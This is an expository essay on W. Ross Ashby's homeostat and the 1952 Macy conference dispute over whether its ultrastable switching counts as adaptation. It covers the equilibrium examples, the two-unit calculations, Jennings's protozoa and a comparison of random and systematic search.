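# The 1952 Macy conference dispute over whether Ashby's homeostat learns or has purposes

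## The homeostat and the meeting where it was challenged

The homeostat was an electromechanical device that the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built in the late 1940s as a model of how a brain adapts to its surroundings. It had four linked units, each with a needle that could swing to either side of a central position. When the links between the units drove the needles away from the centre, switches inside the machine kept changing the links until the needles settled. Ashby described the machine in March 1952 at the ninth Macy conference on cybernetics in New York. (Cybernetics was the mathematician Norbert Wiener's name for the study of control and communication in animals and machines.) Several listeners, most prominently the engineer Julian Bigelow, doubted that the machine's behaviour should be called adaptation or learning. Their exchange bears on the still-debated question of when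 a machine can be said to have purposes of its own.

Ashby (1952) wrote in *Design for a Brain* that physiologists had shown in many ways how closely the brain resembles a machine, while psychologists had established that animals behave purposefully and that learning usually improves their behaviour. He had to reconcile these findings. One of his examples is a student using a compound microscope, which reverses the usual relation between hand and eye. When the specimen appears too far to the right, the student has to push the slide further right to centre it. The student fumbles at first, but after a few days the hand moves correctly. No inborn mechanism can have supplied the reversed movement. Ashby wanted to know what sort of machine could arrive at such a correction without anyone rewiring it.

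### The Macy conferences

The Josiah Macy, Jr. Foundation, a New York charity that supported medical research, paid for ten meetings on cybernetics between 1946 and 1953. A core group of about twenty people came from fields as different as mathematics, physiology and anthropology, and a few guests joined them at each meeting. The encyclopaedia article *Macy conferences* describes the meetings as conversations about research still in progress, less formal than the finished papers of an ordinary conference. Listeners could interrupt at any time. According to the American Society for Cybernetics' *The Macy Conferences*, no proceedings of the first five meetings were published. From the sixth meeting onwards, the foundation published edited transcripts, which included the discussion and its interruptions for all but the last meeting.

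The ninth conference met on 20 and 21 March 1952 at the Beekman Hotel. Nine guests attended, more than at any other meeting in the series. Wiener and the mathematician John von Neumann, the two best-known members of the original group, had already stopped coming. Ashby gave two talks, one on the homeostat and one on whether a chess-playing machine would need random moves to beat a human opponent. He never attended another Macy conference. The homeostat session, printed as Ashby's *Homeostasis*, fills 27 pages of *Cybernetics*, the collected transcripts edited by Claus Pias.

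Warren McCulloch, a neuropsychiatrist, chaired this meeting, as he did all ten. In 1943 he and the mathematician Walter Pitts had written a paper that treated nerve cells as elements of a logical calculus. Bigelow, an electrical engineer, had also written a well-known paper in 1943, with Wiener and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. It defined purposeful behaviour as behaviour that an observer can interpret as directed to a goal. The ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson taught at Yale. Gregory Bateson, an anthropologist, had told the first meeting that learning differed from learning to learn, and had asked whether a computer could do either.

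Ashby, who directed research at Barnwood House, a mental hospital in Gloucester, was explaining both a machine and a theory of animal behaviour. Three other guests matter here. Jerome Wiesner was an electrical engineer from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. J. Z. Young, a British zoologist, had come to speak about learning in the octopus. Henry Quastler, a physician who applied information theory to biology, presented numerical estimates of the complexity of living things.

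### Equilibrium, feedback and essential variables

Ashby begins his account of stability with the standard examples of three kinds of equilibrium. A cube on a table is stable because it rocks back onto its face after a small tilt. A cone balanced on its point is unstable because the lightest touch makes it fall over. A ball is neutral because it rolls a little way and shows no tendency to return. These objects contain only a fixed amount of energy, but Ashby was interested in systems with a steady supply of it.

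The governor on James Watt's steam engine is such a system. The engine turns a pair of weights, which fly further apart as they spin faster. Their separation moves the throttle, which controls the flow of steam. If the engine speeds up, the weights spread, the throttle closes a little and the engine slows again. Cause and effect run in a circle, from speed to weights to steam and back to speed. Engineers call this negative feedback, meaning that a departure from some value produces an effect that reduces the departure.

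Whether a thermostat is stable depends on which way round its parts are connected. If one component is reversed, so that a rise in temperature turns the heating up, any small disturbance grows, which engineers call a runaway. Ashby remarks that one could set no limit to the temperature of such a thermostat without bringing in new topics, such as the melting point of its solder. He lists six effects that the designer of a gas thermostat has to consider, from the swelling of a capsule to the size of a flame. Even when five of them are settled, the stability of the whole still depends on the sixth. Stability in this sense is a property of the combination, not of any single part.

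Living bodies are full of such circuits. The American physiologist Walter Cannon coined the term homeostasis for the processes that keep a body's internal conditions steady, and Peter Asaro, in *An historical essay on cybernetics*, traces Ashby's theory back to Cannon's work. Blood sugar is one example. By Ashby's account, the concentration of glucose should not fall below about 0.06 per cent, or the tissues starve, and should not rise above about 0.18 per cent. At about 0.07 per cent, the adrenal glands release adrenaline, which makes the liver turn its stores into glucose, and the animal gets hungry and looks for food. When the concentration climbs too high, the pancreas releases more insulin, the liver takes glucose out of the blood, and the kidneys begin to excrete it. Some of these circuits pass through the outside world. Sweating, for example, cools the body only if the surrounding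 air can take up the moisture.

Ashby used the term "essential variables" for the quantities that must stay within limits if an animal is to survive. These variables are linked, so a large change in one soon changes the others. If a rat's pulse drops to zero, for example, the rat soon stops breathing and cools to room temperature. At the meeting he compared the animal to an engineer at a ship's control panel, who watches a row of dials and acts to keep each pointer within its proper range. He saw no difference in principle between the two tasks, and accordingly defined adaptive behaviour as behaviour that keeps the essential variables within their limits.

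Ashby built the homeostat to show how a system that starts with its parts in the wrong order might get them into the right one. A student at a microscope starts with the order wrong, whereas a governor leaves the factory with its parts in the right order, and natural selection has already set the right order for the control of blood sugar.

### How the homeostat worked

Ashby began building the machine in 1946, partly from surplus Royal Air Force switchgear, and first showed it in public in 1948. He describes its construction in stages, which matter because much of the later argument depended on exactly what the machine did and what he had done beforehand.

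Each of the four units has a pivoting magnet on top, called the needle. The needle's angle from the centre is the quantity that matters. The needle carries a wire that dips into a trough of water. Electrodes at the two ends of the trough hold one end at a higher voltage than the other, so the voltage the wire picks up depends on how far the needle has swung and to which side. The wire leads to a valve (a vacuum tube), and a constant current feeds the valve's circuit. When the needle points to the centre, the valve passes exactly that current and there is no output. When the needle moves, the valve passes more or less current, and the difference leaves the unit as its output. This output is a direct current roughly proportional to the needle's deviation, and its direction depends on whether the needle has swung left or right.

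Each unit sends its output to the other three and can also feed it back to itself. The four incoming currents run through four coils around the unit's magnet, and the force that turns the magnet is roughly the sum of their effects, with currents in opposite directions cancelling. Each current passes through two controls on its way to the coil. The commutator sets the current's direction, and hence whether a neighbour's swing to the right turns this magnet right or left. The potentiometer sets how much of the current gets through. With four units, four inputs to each and two controls on every input, the operator has 32 knobs to set. Four units that all act on one another contain twenty different closed circuits, so it is hard to tell by inspection what a particular setting of the knobs will do.

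With some knob settings, the needles move to the centre and push back against a finger that displaces them, while with others they run to the ends of their troughs. Up to this point the homeostat is an ordinary feedback machine that can be connected in an unusually large number of ways, all set by the operator.

Each unit also has a uniselector, a stepping switch with 25 positions of the sort then common in telephone exchanges. The operator can route the incoming currents through the uniselector instead of the hand controls. Each position holds a different set of fixed components that replace the commutator and the potentiometer. Ashby chose their values from the table of random numbers in Fisher and Yates's *Statistical Tables*. A relay connects the needle to the switch. At small deviations the unit's output current is too weak to close the relay, but at about 45 degrees from the centre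 it becomes strong enough. The closed relay powers the uniselector's coil, and a separate device interrupts that circuit at regular intervals, so the switch steps from position to position while the needle stays beyond the limit. Once the needle comes back inside, the relay opens and the switch stays where it is.

A setting of the whole machine consists of one position on each of its four uniselector switches. Each switch has 25 positions, so there are 25 × 25 × 25 × 25, or 390,625, possible settings. Ashby concedes that not all of them differ in effect, but there are enough to be practically endless.

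The homeostat's switching was random only in a limited sense. Chance entered when Ashby copied numbers out of the table and wired them in. After that the machine was determinate, meaning that the positions of its four needles and four switches were enough to fix everything it would do next. The order of the switch positions was still random with respect to their usefulness, because nothing in the wiring made the next position any likelier to work than the last.

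Ashby named the general property ultrastability. An ultrastable system changes its own organisation whenever an essential variable leaves its limits, so it can come to rest only in an organisation that keeps those variables within them. Ashby described this as selection, in which the system rejects patterns of behaviour that take a variable to its limit and retains those that do not. The homeostat does not compare settings or estimate how good they are, and it keeps each setting until an essential variable leaves its limits.

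In the homeostat, the needles' deviations represent the essential variables. At the meeting, Ashby called the centre the optimum and 45 degrees the "lethal" state that the brain has to avoid. He was more precise in *Design for a Brain*, where he wrote that an animal's internal switches must act some way before the limit compatible with life, because a dead animal makes no further trials. The 45-degree angle is therefore better understood as a warning point short of the lethal limit.

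### Two units worked through

The behaviour of the full machine is hard to follow on paper, but two units are enough to show why one setting fails and another holds. Ashby shows that if friction in the troughs is heavy enough, momentum drops out, and the speed of each needle depends only on where the needles are. Let x be the deviation of the first needle and y that of the second, and suppose that

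dx/dt = −x + 2y

dy/dt = ax − y

The terms −x and −y mean that each needle, left alone, would drift back to the centre. The 2 is the strength with which the second unit acts on the first, and the operator has fixed it by hand. The number a is the strength and direction of the first unit's action on the second, and the second unit's uniselector controls it. (Ashby took the machine's actual values to lie between −1 and +1. The 2 is larger so that two units suffice to produce a runaway.)

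To find out whether the needles settle, suppose that both deviations change in proportion to e^(λt), where λ is a rate of growth. Substituting this into the two equations gives λx = −x + 2y and λy = ax − y, and eliminating x and y leaves (λ + 1)² = 2a. The possible rates are therefore

λ = −1 ± √(2a)

A deviation grows if its rate has a positive real part and dies away if the real part is negative. The needles return to the centre after every small push only if both rates have negative real parts.

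Suppose the uniselector is at a position where a = 1. The rates are about +0.41 and −2.41, and the positive rate makes the setting unstable. If the second needle is pushed one degree to the right while the first is at the centre, it falls back at first to about three quarters of a degree. But it has also drawn the first needle to the right, and the first needle, acting through a, then pulls the second to the right. Both needles now move outward, and the deviation soon doubles every 1.7 units of time. After about eleven units the second needle reaches 45 degrees, its relay closes and the uniselector steps.

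If the next position gives a = −1, the square root is imaginary, so the needles swing from side to side. Both rates have real part −1, so the swings shrink. When the first needle is to the right, it now pushes the second to the left. The second needle starts back at once, the relay opens, and the switching stops. One full swing takes about 4.4 units of time, during which the deviation shrinks to roughly a hundredth of its initial size. If an observer then pushed either needle, it would come back.

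The size of a matters as well as its sign. At a = 0.25 the first unit still reinforces the second, but too weakly to overcome the needles' own tendency to return, so both rates are negative. The system is stable when a is below 0.5. If the uniselector's values were spread evenly between −1 and +1, three quarters of them would be stable. Ashby's formula gives the average number of trials as one divided by the chance that any one trial succeeds, so the switch would need an average of one and a third trials. His mathematical appendix has an example with the same pair of rates. Two small systems joined by one connection give −1 and −1, and joined by another they give +0.414 and −2.414, with no change inside either system.

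### Reversing a connection

Another demonstration, also with two units, best conveys what Ashby thought he had built. The operator controlled by hand how unit 1 affected unit 2, while the uniselector in unit 1 controlled how unit 2 affected unit 1. Ashby prints the tracings, which show a needle's side-to-side movement as up and down.

The pair was stable at first. When the operator pushed needle 2 up, needle 1 followed it up, and both returned. The operator then flipped the commutator, so that unit 1 acted on unit 2 in the opposite direction. The circuit now magnified deviations instead of correcting them, and the needles ran out past the limit. The uniselector in unit 1 moved one step, and the new position happened to be stable. When the operator pushed needle 2 up again, needle 1 went down. The uniselector's step had reversed the second half of the circuit, which cancelled the operator's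 reversal of the first half. The operator flipped the commutator once more. This time the uniselector changed three times before the needles settled, and another push showed that needle 1's response had reversed again.

Ashby suggests reading unit 1 as an organism, unit 2 as its environment, and the operator as an experimenter who changes the conditions so that the organism must act in the opposite way to survive. On this reading, the machine has done something like what the student does at the microscope. The task was easy, though. The circuit mostly needed a change of direction, and when values are drawn evenly from either side of zero, about half the positions will supply one. The one trial it took on the first occasion and the three on the second are roughly what chance would give. The tracings show that the machine compensates and that nobody outside it chose the position that achieved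 this.

Ashby uses an automatic pilot to show how the homeostat differs from a good governor. A correctly connected autopilot rolls the aeroplane to the left when it tips to the right, and keeps it level through rough air. If a mechanic connects the ailerons in reverse, the same device will increase every roll and never correct itself. A homeostat connected this way would also begin by making the roll worse. But the growing deviation would set its switches moving, and at the first suitable position it would start to level the aeroplane and would go on doing so. The example assumes that the switches reach a suitable position before the aeroplane hits the ground, and Ashby admits that the machine was not well suited to flying.

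He also claimed that an ultrastable system needs fewer design decisions. To stabilise an ordinary linear system with a thousand variables, a designer has to adjust at least a thousand quantities correctly. Ashby estimated that the designer of an ultrastable system of the same size would have to specify only about six things. This figure doesn't include how long the switching would take.

Besides reversing a wire, Ashby tested the finished machine with complications he had not thought of while building it. In one test, with three units running, he joined the magnets of two with a light glass fibre so that they could only move together. This constraint made the system unstable. The uniselectors stepped until they reached a setting at which the needles settled with the fibre in place. When the operator lifted the fibre away, the system became unstable again. The machine had reached a setting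 that was stable only with an obstacle Ashby had not planned for, which is perhaps the strongest evidence in the book that the result did not simply repeat his instructions. However, Ashby had chosen the rule for when to switch and the angle of 45 degrees.

Ashby asked his audience in New York to accept that an animal learns to cope with its surroundings by the process that the homeostat displays, changing its internal connections without foresight until its essential variables stay within limits. He also asked them to accept that this process is adaptation in the full sense of the word, whether it occurs in a nervous system or in four boxes of switchgear.

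## Does staying within safe limits count as adaptation?

Ashby's argument that the homeostat adapts has three premises. The first is that an animal stays alive only while a few essential variables remain within limits. The second is that behaviour that keeps them there is adaptive. The third is that the homeostat keeps its needles, which stand for essential variables, within limits. The first premise is close to true by definition, since Ashby picked out the essential variables as the ones on which survival depends. The second and third raise most of the difficulty.

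### From equilibrium to survival

Ashby published an early version of the argument in his 1940 paper "Adaptiveness and Equilibrium". He reasoned that an unstable system destroys itself, so anything that persists through the small disturbances every physical body receives must be stable. Adaptive behaviour enables an animal to go on existing, so he concluded that it must be a kind of stable equilibrium. He granted that this might sound dogmatic, but he could "see no escape from this deduction".

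Ashby's own example of neutral equilibrium is a counterexample, because a ball nudged across a table persists in its new place although its position was never stable. The deduction also covers too much. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby quotes the physiologist Ivan Pavlov, who held that a stone, like an animal, can exist only while its internal forces balance the external ones. If stones qualify, stability alone cannot explain what distinguishes a cat from a stone. The word "equilibrium" is also misleading because it suggests rest, and a healthy heart never comes to rest. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, a notebook page on his work, suggests replacing the word with "attractor", the set of states towards which a system tends, which can be a repeating cycle.

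The definition in the 1952 book is narrower and better. Behaviour is adaptive if it keeps the variables that matter for survival within their limits, even if they keep moving between those limits. Ashby had considered calling behaviour adaptive when an animal "responds correctly to a stimulus", but he rejected this because it assumes an experimenter who supplies the stimulus, and because "correctly" can then only mean what the experimenter thinks the animal ought to do.

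Ashby's main illustration is a kitten meeting a fire for the first time. It may stalk the fire, sniff at it, walk into it, or sit too far away and stay cold. An experienced cat moves closer as the fire burns low and retreats as it flares up. An observer who knows nothing about the cat's brain can still measure its skin temperature and find that the temperature now varies less. Ashby applies the same interpretation to houses and motor cars, whose roofs, windows, springs and brakes keep some bodily quantity closer to a tolerable value.

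Ashby saw that his definition had limits. He conceded that it was hard to say whether the Roman soldier who killed Archimedes was better adapted than Archimedes, and replied that he was dealing mainly with simpler creatures. He also set aside behaviour that serves the species instead of the individual, so his definition covers only the kind of adaptation that keeps a single animal alive. A bird that goes hungry while it feeds its chicks does badly by his measure, though most biologists would call its behaviour adaptive.

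Even for a single animal, behaviour counts as adaptation only if it helps keep the variables within limits, so their staying there is not enough. Ashby writes that an adapted mechanism holds a variable within narrower limits than if nothing opposed the disturbance. Di Paolo (2006), in lecture slides on Ashby's theory, includes this requirement in the definition by asking whether behaviour "contributes to" keeping the variables viable.

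The homeostat does not make this comparison. In the earlier example of two units, the uniselector sets a number a, the strength with which the first unit acts on the second. If a is zero, the second unit receives nothing from the first. Both needles still return to the centre, because each drifts back when left alone, so the uniselector stays where it is. If the second unit stands for an organism and the first for its environment, the organism has "adapted" by not responding to its environment at all. The machine stops changing its settings once the needles are inside the limit, whatever keeps them there.

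At the New York meeting, Ashby concluded from his comparison with the ship's engineer that the problem was "uniform between the inanimate and the animate". His claim was that living and nonliving things face the same problem. It doesn't require that solving the problem be enough to make something alive, and it isn't enough, since a ship whose dials all read correctly is not alive.

Ashby was similarly careful in describing the machine. He said that the central position of a needle counted "arbitrarily" as the optimum, and that the return of the needles "corresponds to the behavior of the adapted organism". If the needles stay at the ends of their troughs, the only consequence for the homeostat is more switching. The third premise is therefore true only once someone has decided that the needles represent quantities that matter. Given that decision, the homeostat is a working model of adaptation.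 Whether the machine itself also adapts depends on where its limits come from, which the argument has not yet established.

### The environment as an operator

Before describing the machine, Ashby wanted the audience to agree on how to state the animal's problem. He represented the environment by an operator, E, a rule that takes what the animal does and gives what happens as a result. The brain's task is to turn itself into the inverse, E⁻¹, which takes the result the animal needs and gives the action that will produce it. When a student uses a microscope, E reverses left and right, so the student's brain has to learn to reverse them again to cancel the first reversal.

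A pair of taps shows what the notation involves. Let h be the flow of hot water and c the flow of cold, in litres a minute. The bather cares about the total flow, t = h + c, and about the excess of hot over cold, d = h − c. These two equations are E. Solving them gives the inverse:

h = (t + d)/2

c = (t − d)/2

To get ten litres of water with two more litres of hot than cold, the bather sets the hot tap to six and the cold tap to four. If both taps are connected to the cold main, no setting will give warm water, and E has no inverse. Ashby said that in such a case the organism cannot find a solution and dies. He added that where an inverse exists, the animal may find several solutions. In strict algebra an inverse is unique, so he must have used the term more loosely to mean any rule that produces the needed result. With two hot taps, for example, the bather could divide the six litres of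 hot water between them in many ways.

Ashby then asked whether E could have a meaningful and rigorous form if the environment contained delays and was grossly non-linear, meaning that doubling an action need not double its effect. Bigelow answered, "In general, no." Wiesner and Pitts disagreed with him. Pitts said it was certain that E could be defined, and when Ashby asked again, Wiesner replied, "By definition, yes." Ashby recorded the point in his journal with some satisfaction. As he understood Pitts, if the environment is a physical mechanism, its existence guarantees that E is well defined.

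The two sides were probably answering different questions. Pitts and Wiesner were right that if the environment is determinate, its present state and the animal's actions fix what happens next, so a rule connecting them exists whether or not anyone can write it down. But an engineer who is asked for a rigorous form may well take that to mean an expression he can calculate with, and non-linear systems with delays generally have no such expression.

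E may also have no inverse that an organism could use. If E delays every effect by two seconds, its exact inverse would have to act two seconds before the need arose. Staying within limits is much easier than inverting E. A person in a shower that responds slowly can keep the water comfortable by making small changes and waiting.

The two-unit example shows the gap. If the environment doubles whatever it receives, the literal inverse is to halve it, which means setting a at 0.5. The rates of growth are then 0 and −2, so a push can leave a deviation that neither grows nor dies away, whereas every value of a below 0.5 brings the needles back. So the homeostat isn't searching for an inverse, and it needs no formula for E, because it tries its settings against the environment itself. Ashby told the meeting that he had introduced E and its inverse "merely" to state the problem clearly, and Bigelow's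 doubt counts more against that notation than against the machine.

In 1970, Ashby and the engineer Roger Conant argued that the simplest of the most successful regulators must be a model of the system it regulates. Their argument does not require the system to be linear or continuous, but it assumes a given rule that determines the outcome from the states of the system and the regulator. Pitts and Wiesner had accepted this existence claim in 1952, but it does not explain how an animal could come to embody such a model.

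### Environments that come apart

Ashby insisted on the environment because, as he told the meeting, "Without an environment, 'right' and 'wrong' have no meaning." His book gives the example of an engine-driver with a hand on the throttle. Bending the elbow closes the throttle from one side of the cab and opens it from the other, so no one could tell from the driver's nerves and muscles alone which movement was correct.

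Ashby then described the kind of environment he thought animals mostly live in. It lies between an environment where everything affects everything else and one that falls into separate pieces. Its parts are "temporarily separable, and yet by no means permanently separable", and he said that this intermediate kind was common.

Bigelow objected that our environment contains few such phenomena, and that the independence Ashby described sounded mathematical but "does not exist in the real world". The psychologist Heinrich Klüver liked Ashby's attention to the environment, which he had found lacking in the other models presented at these meetings, but he had not understood how a constancy could work as a barrier.

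Ashby explained that a variable locked at one value cuts a system into parts. If two tanks are joined by a pipe with a valve, for example, filling one raises the level in the other only while the valve is open. Similarly, if A can affect C only by changing B, C is independent of A as long as B stays constant. A and C are connected again once B can change.

Ashby writes in the preface to his book that ultrastability is inadequate in systems that lack part-functions, his term for variables that stay constant for some periods and change in others. If every part of the environment affects every other, a change in behaviour that deals with one danger will disturb the animal's adjustment to all the rest, so the animal has to get every adjustment right at once. If Bigelow was right about the real world, the homeostat would be a model of adaptation only for very small problems.

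Bigelow had a point if Ashby's claim is read strictly, since some slight influence nearly always gets through. But the theory only requires the influence to be too weak to push an essential variable past its limit. A cat by the fire is still connected to the weather outside, but for hours at a time the weather makes no difference to its skin. Doors, walls, and thresholds below which a sense organ does not respond all have this effect. Ashby's claim that such environments are common is plausible on this looser reading. At the meeting, neither he nor Bigelow offered a measurement of how common they are.

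### Paramecium, Stentor and the ant

Bigelow complained that Ashby's machine might be "a beautiful replica of something, but heaven only knows what". It resembled no animal, unlike the mechanical mouse that the engineer Claude Shannon had built to run a maze. The lack of resemblance is a weak objection on its own, because a model can reproduce what a thing does without looking like it. *The Action of the Brain*, a comparison of Ashby with Alan Turing, describes Ashby's functionalism as biological and essentially Darwinian. On such a view, a mechanism's role in survival matters more than its appearance. But if the homeostat reproduces only a return to safe limits, it models a thermostat as much as a cat. Unlike a thermostat, it also tries things blindly, so its value as a model of animals depends a good deal on whether they do the same.

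Hutchinson, the ecologist, asked whether Ashby regarded the random searching of the lower animals as comparable to the uniselector. Ashby said yes. Hutchinson replied that nothing in the machine reminded him of how invertebrates behave, and Bigelow agreed. They discussed an ant hunting for sugar cubes dropped on a table, and Hutchinson did not see the machine's "fluttering oscillation" in such an animal.

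Ashby answered by asking, more broadly, whether it was not typical of living things to take steps to restore their normal condition when something threatened their lives. Hutchinson agreed that it was, but this concedes little, since a thermostat restores its normal condition without trying anything. Ashby then added that random trying in difficult situations had been described "over and over again from Paramecium upwards". When Quastler suggested that random searching was surely not the only way an organism finds a favourable condition, Ashby replied, "I don't know of any other way an organism can do it."

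The remark about Paramecium was based largely on the observations of Herbert Spencer Jennings, an American zoologist who studied single-celled animals at the start of the twentieth century. Jennings was arguing against the physiologist Jacques Loeb. As *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* (2021) recounts, Loeb explained many animal movements as tropisms, direct reactions to a force such as light that falls unequally on the body, much as some plants turn their leaves towards the sun. An animal moved by a tropism doesn't need to try anything, so Jennings's descriptions of trial in such simple creatures were valuable to Ashby.

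Paramecium is a single-celled organism that swims by beating the fine hairs on its surface. When it meets hot water or a strong chemical, it backs away, turns, and swims off in a new direction. Jennings found that it always turns towards the side opposite its mouth, wherever the stimulus is. If he touched it on that side with a fine glass point, it turned towards the point. This is blind in the sense Ashby needed, because the direction of the turn doesn't depend on where safety lies. In water at 38 degrees, the animals kept backing and turning for two or three minutes until they died, much as a homeostat keeps changing its settings when none of them is stable.

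Ashby named Paramecium as the humblest example of random trying, but it tests directions in order rather than drawing them from a table of random numbers. As it turns, it swings its front end round in a circle and draws in a little water from each direction, and it moves forward when the water no longer contains the irritant. Jennings described this as "systematically testing the surroundings".

In his book, Ashby relies more heavily on Stentor, a trumpet-shaped cell that lives attached by its foot inside a tube. Jennings let a stream of carmine, a red powder, drift onto it. At first the animal carried on as usual, then it bent to one side. If the powder kept coming, it briefly reversed the beat of its hairs to drive the water away, and if that failed, it contracted into its tube for about half a minute. When it emerged and met the powder again, it contracted at once. After ten or fifteen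 minutes, it tore itself loose and swam off to build a tube elsewhere.

Much of Stentor's behavior fits an ultrastable system, since its responses keep changing until the irritation stops. Ashby's definition of trial and error, however, requires each trial to be unrelated to the one before and no better than it, only different. Stentor does not meet that condition well, because it usually begins with responses that let it keep feeding and later turns to those that make it lose food or its home.

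Recent work supports this part of Jennings's account. One team repeated his experiment with polystyrene beads in place of carmine. The review *Perspectives on Principles of Cellular Behavior from the Biophysics of Protists* (2023) describes experiments on Stentor as demonstrating "sequential logic" in its avoidance reactions. A uniselector also moves through its positions in a fixed sequence, but they are not ordered from mild to drastic.

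Ashby also had an argument that does not depend on resemblance. If a drug slows a frog's heart at every test one day and speeds it up at every test the next morning, something must have changed overnight. It must also have stayed constant before and after the change, or the results would not have been so regular. By the same reasoning, an animal that behaves steadily in one way and then steadily in another must contain something that switches. This is a good argument for internal switches, but it does not support the idea that they change in random order, because an animal with a fixed list of responses would contain switches too.

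Ashby overstated the claim that organisms have no other way. A chilled man shivers without first trying something else, and the glands that control blood sugar also act without a search. Ashby knew this. His book distinguishes two meanings of adaptation, the process by which a species acquired the ability to shiver and the event in which one of its members starts shivering. He could say that natural selection, which itself works by trial, supplied the mechanism. His reply to Quastler is defensible if it concerns how a new mechanism first arises. But Hutchinson had asked how an animal moves when looking for food, and on that question Jennings's evidence is closer to Hutchinson's view than Ashby allowed.

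### Four cases

A marble in a bowl rolls back when someone pushes it aside. If an observer decides that its distance from the bottom is the variable that matters, the marble keeps that variable within limits. This would not have embarrassed Ashby, who was willing to say that a pendulum "seeks the centre" as long as nobody took the phrase to imply a mind. One could exclude the marble because its position is not essential to it, since a marble on the floor is still a marble. But that test also excludes the thermostat, which survives a cold room, and the homeostat, which survives a wandering needle. All three pass if an observer may choose the variables.

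Ultrastability distinguishes the homeostat from the marble in a bowl and the thermostat, because only the homeostat can recover from a fault in its own correcting mechanism. If the bowl is turned upside down, the marble rolls away and doesn't return. A thermostat with a reversed connection can't bring the temperature back either.

Ashby explains why the line between the homeostat and an ordinary stable system is not sharp. If an observer records the positions of the four switches along with those of the four needles, the homeostat has one unchanging pattern of behaviour, as an ordinary stable system does. It is then like a marble rolling through a landscape with a very large number of hollows. The difference appears only when the observer treats the needles as the behaviour and the switches as the organisation behind it. That division is reasonable, since the switches stay still for long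 periods while the needles move, but it is a choice about how to describe the machine.

An animal that changes its diet may resemble either the homeostat or the thermostat. If its usual seeds run out and its blood sugar drops, it may sample other foods and keep eating one that restores the level. This is the homeostat's pattern, and the comparison with the machine is strongest here. A bird that switches from insects to berries every autumn because an inborn mechanism responds to the shortening days is more like the thermostat, with natural selection as the designer. An observer who saw only the change of food could not tell which kind of animal it was.

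Another case is a well-fed animal that finds a food more nourishing than its seeds and switches to it. Ultrastability doesn't explain the switch, because no essential variable has left its limits.

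## Is random search any better than systematic search?

When an essential variable leaves its limits, the homeostat starts trying other settings. Ashby thought living things had to do the same, through trials unrelated to what will work. He noted in his diary that Bigelow insisted random search had no advantage over systematic search. The subject came up in both of Ashby's talks, and simple counting settles much of the question.

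### What "random" meant

During the homeostat session, Wiesner called the machine "randomly operated". Ashby interrupted: "Just a minute. I don't like the term 'randomly operated.'" He explained that what the machine did depended determinately on whether its essential variables were inside or outside their limits.

Ashby was right, since chance had entered only through the random numbers he wired in. His search was random only in that its order was unrelated to which settings were stable. A coin toss is random in a stronger sense, because earlier tosses don't determine the next one.

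That is a weak property, and a systematic search usually has it too. Someone who tries to open a suitcase by dialling 000, 001, 002 and so on knows no more about the right number than someone who dials at random. This systematic search is as blind as Ashby's and differs only in that it never repeats a trial, whereas a random search may.

The homeostat's search falls between random and systematic. Each of its four switches steps through its positions in a fixed order, but only while its own needle is beyond the limit. If all four needles stayed beyond the limit and the switches stepped together, the machine would return to its first combination after 25 steps, having tried 25 of the 390,625 possible combinations. Normally the needles cross the limit at different moments, so the switches get out of step and the machine tries more combinations. It keeps no record of the combinations that have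 failed, so it can return to one of them. Independent random draws are the nearest simple model, and Ashby's formula for the average number of trials assumes them.

### Counting the trials

Suppose there are N settings and k of them are stable. If every trial is a fresh random draw, each has a chance of k/N of succeeding, and the average number of trials is

N/k

For a systematic search, imagine the settings in a row, in the order of trial. The k stable ones divide the N − k failures into k + 1 groups: one before the first stable setting, one after the last, and the rest in between. If the positions of the stable settings have no relation to the order, no group is longer on average than any other, so each contains (N − k)/(k + 1) failures. The search has to get through the first group and then make one more trial, so the average is

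(N − k)/(k + 1) + 1 = (N + 1)/(k + 1)

If only one of the homeostat's 390,625 settings is stable, random search needs 390,625 trials on average and systematic search needs 195,313. Ashby had fitted a device that let the switches step only about every two or three seconds, because it takes time to see whether a setting works. At two and a half seconds a trial, random search would take about eleven days and systematic search just under six. If 39 settings are stable, or about one in ten thousand, the averages are about 10,016 and 9,766 trials. Both searches then take nearly seven hours, and systematic search finishes ten minutes sooner.

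Bigelow was therefore right that random search is slower on average. There is also no upper limit on the number of trials it may need. If only one setting is stable, a systematic search must find it by the 390,625th trial, but a random search has a 37 per cent chance of not having found it by then. If k settings are stable, searching systematically reduces the average number of trials by about one part in k + 1, which is half when k is 1 and almost nothing when k is in the hundreds. In a machine with as many settings as the homeostat, a blind search can finish in a reasonable time only if many settings are stable, and in that case avoiding repeats makes little difference.

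*Worse Than Random* uses a combination lock to explain why avoiding repeats helps. Entering a random combination each time is better than entering 0-0-0-0 again after it fails. According to the essay, this is because the first failure shows that 0-0-0-0 does not work, and this knowledge is "quite a different thing from randomness". A searcher who used all such knowledge would never repeat a failed combination.

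This reasoning applies better to a lock than to an animal, because a lock's combination stays the same, whereas a response that failed in the morning may work in the afternoon. Ashby also warned that a system that moves on too quickly may reject a good setting before its effects can show. A systematic search that wrongly rejects the only stable setting will not try it again until it has tried all the others, while a random search may return to it at any time.

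Systematic search can also be much slower when the stable settings are clustered in the search order, whereas the formula assumes they are scattered. Suppose the four switches turn like the wheels of a car's mileage counter, with the fourth switch slowest, and that all 39 stable settings need the fourth switch in the same position. The search succeeds after about 391 trials if that is the switch's first position, but only after more than 375,000 failures if it is the last. The average over all 25 positions is about 187,900 trials, while random search averages 10,016 however the stable settings are arranged. Such clustering is quite likely in the homeostat, because one bad connection on one switch can make every setting that includes it unstable.

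Bigelow could have replied that an engineer who knew the fourth switch was decisive would make it turn fastest, but a blind searcher doesn't know this. The best blind method is to shuffle all the settings and try each one once, which takes 9,766 trials on average wherever the stable settings are. This combines Ashby's random order with Bigelow's rule against repeats, but it requires storing the shuffled list or some rule for generating it.

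### What an animal can know

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready published the no-free-lunch theorem, a general result about blind search. They compared search methods by averaging their results over every possible way of assigning outcomes to a finite set of settings. On that average, all methods that never repeat a setting do equally well. For example, three settings that are each either stable or unstable give eight possible cases. The first setting a method tries is stable in four of them. In the four cases where the first is unstable, the second is stable in two, and in the two cases still left, the third is stable in one. These numbers are the same for any order of trial. One method can do better than another only if it suits the cases that actually arise, and it must then do worse in others.

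Ashby came close to this idea the year after the meeting. A summary in *Volume 18 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal* (1953) states that if the environment is not constrained, the cortex can do no better than search at random. Another entry adds that if the environment "offers constraint, the cortex can profit". A constraint here is a regularity that rules out some possibilities. For example, if the smell of food gets stronger nearer the food, an animal can compare two sniffs to tell which way to go.

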